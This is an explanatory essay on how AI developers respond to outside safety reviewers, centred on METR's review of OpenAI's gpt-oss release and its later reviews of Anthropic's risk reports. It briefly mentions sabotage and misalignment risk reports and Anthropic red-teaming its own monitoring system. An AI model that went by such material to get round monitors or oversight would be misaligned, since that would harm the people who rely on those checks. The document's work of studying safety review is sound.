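Several of the changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to work out what is wrong with a laboratory procedure. According to METR (2025), the test mattered so much because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A fault in ProtocolQA could therefore have affected whether OpenAI judged a model to have reached the threshold.

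OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overestimated models' performance. It also trained the dangerous version of gpt-oss on more examples of faulty procedures, some of which it made by having o3 insert errors. Finally, it added a new test based on 52 unpublished procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. The test had three questions on each procedure, 156 in total, which the models were unlikely to have seen. Every model scored below 36.4 per cent, the mark that separated the top fifth of the human experts from the rest.

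This is the strongest example of criticism leading to better evidence. OpenAI ran the new tests before the release, and the new questions made it less likely that models had scored well by reproducing memorized published answers. The evidence did not change OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss-120b was below the High threshold, and OpenAI released the model.

One reviewer wanted OpenAI to stop using ProtocolQA for this judgement because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI declined, arguing that ProtocolQA measured something the other tests missed and that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for the release. This defence is reasonable, though dropping the only test on which o3 had not beaten the experts could have made a High rating more likely. OpenAI's decision is easier to accept because the models also did worse than the strongest experts on the new test.

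The numbers in the two accounts don't quite match. METR made 17 of the recommendations, and it wrote that OpenAI counted 9 of these as adopted. METR's own table gives:

- 5 of 7 on getting the model to perform at its best
- 2 of 6 on additional tests
- 0 of 1 on safeguards
- 1 of 3 on other information

These add up to 8. The difference is probably METR's request that OpenAI publish clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI listed this as implemented, but METR thought OpenAI had only partly complied. When METR raised the issue again after the release, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risk but would not share them. Outsiders can therefore check many of the scores, but they can't tell exactly what score would have worried OpenAI.

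OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations. It rejected eight others without giving its reasons in the model card, although METR wrote that it had received reasons for the recommendations OpenAI did not adopt.

The reviewers also had a narrow task. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A reviewer who thought no open release was safe could not have raised that objection through this process. The adoption rate of one half therefore applies only to fairly small technical changes.

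Neither Google nor Meta appears to have published a comparable list of recommendations and responses. Both gave METR some access for its *Frontier Risk Report*, but that doesn't show whether they changed anything afterwards. Google DeepMind's new policy on stealth and situational awareness is its closest example of a change that might reflect outside criticism, but the policy appeared shortly before Barrett and colleagues' review and doesn't credit them.

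### Why credit is hard to assign

A developer's staff may have thought of an improvement before a critic suggested it. For example, on 12 March 2026 METR published a recommendation that Anthropic test its monitoring system by attacking it. According to METR's list of updates, on 26 March it published the results of a three-week attack by one of its staff, so the work must have started before the recommendation appeared. METR may have suggested the idea earlier in private, or Anthropic may have proposed it. The publication dates alone would suggest that Anthropic acted on the published advice within two weeks.

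Confidentiality can also remove the evidence that criticism worked. METR's account of the gpt-oss review originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's early draft and the published paper. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, and METR did. Without that comparison, readers can't see what OpenAI changed after hearing from reviewers.

METR partly solves this problem by publishing two reviews. If an objection appears in the first and not in the second, readers know METR thought the revision dealt with it. They also know when this happened, which rules out many other explanations. The method works less well when the second review describes changes that the developer has only promised. It also can't show whether the developer would have made the same changes without the review.

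A published change log would help more if it recorded the reason for each change as well as the date. For the Mythos Preview correction, Anthropic could simply have written, "A reader pointed out on 8 April that we had not shown we could keep risks low, so we narrowed the claim." If an employee had noticed the problem, Anthropic could have written that instead. Developers should also keep the old version online so that readers can check whether the log describes the change fairly.

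For longer reviews, a developer could reply to each numbered objection, as OpenAI did with some of its 22 recommendations. Each reply should include who made the objection, what the developer changed and why it rejected anything. OpenAI's card doesn't match recommendations to reviewers, which makes the numbers hard to reconcile. Twelve of the 22 recommendations were urgent. METR made 17 of the 22 and labelled 6 of those urgent, which leaves 6 urgent recommendations for the other reviewers, but only 5 of the 22 weren't METR's. Perhaps two reviewers made the same suggestion and disagreed about its urgency.

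Written replies take time, and a developer can use them to look responsive. It could accept 20 small corrections and reject the only objection that threatens its conclusion, then report that it had adopted 95 per cent of the advice. It could also claim that it had planned an improvement before critics suggested it. An evaluator with access to internal records could check for a plan dated before the criticism.

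### Reviews that arrive after the release

Most of METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports could not have affected the release of the models they discussed. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public before METR received either report about it, and METR published its reviews even later.

| Anthropic document | Published | METR's review | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report for Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March | 4 weeks |
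| February risk report, section on automated research | Late February | 8 May | About 10 weeks |
| August risk report, section on misalignment | 14 August | 20 October | Almost 10 weeks |
| August risk report, section on automated research | 14 August | 5 November | Almost 12 weeks |

METR's review in May applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had already announced a more capable model, Mythos Preview, so the review was out of date as a guide to the company's latest work. Its criticisms of the survey were still useful because Anthropic could apply them to its next survey.

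A late review can still lead a developer to restrict a model that runs on the developer's own computers. If METR had found a serious danger in Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have added safeguards or withdrawn the model. OpenAI cannot do either with gpt-oss because other people have their own copies. Getting advice before the release therefore mattered much more for gpt-oss. Its reviewers did give their advice before the release, although METR did not publish its account until October 2025.

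Reviewers have a better chance of influencing a launch when they test the model beforehand. METR published summaries of such evaluations for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but neither company is known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of METR's findings. We should expect a launch to go ahead unchanged if METR finds no serious problem, so these cases don't show that a company would ignore a warning.

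METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic may yet affect a decision. Anthropic's policy requires the next risk report by mid-February 2027. Anthropic could use that report to say whether it now agrees with METR that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by July.
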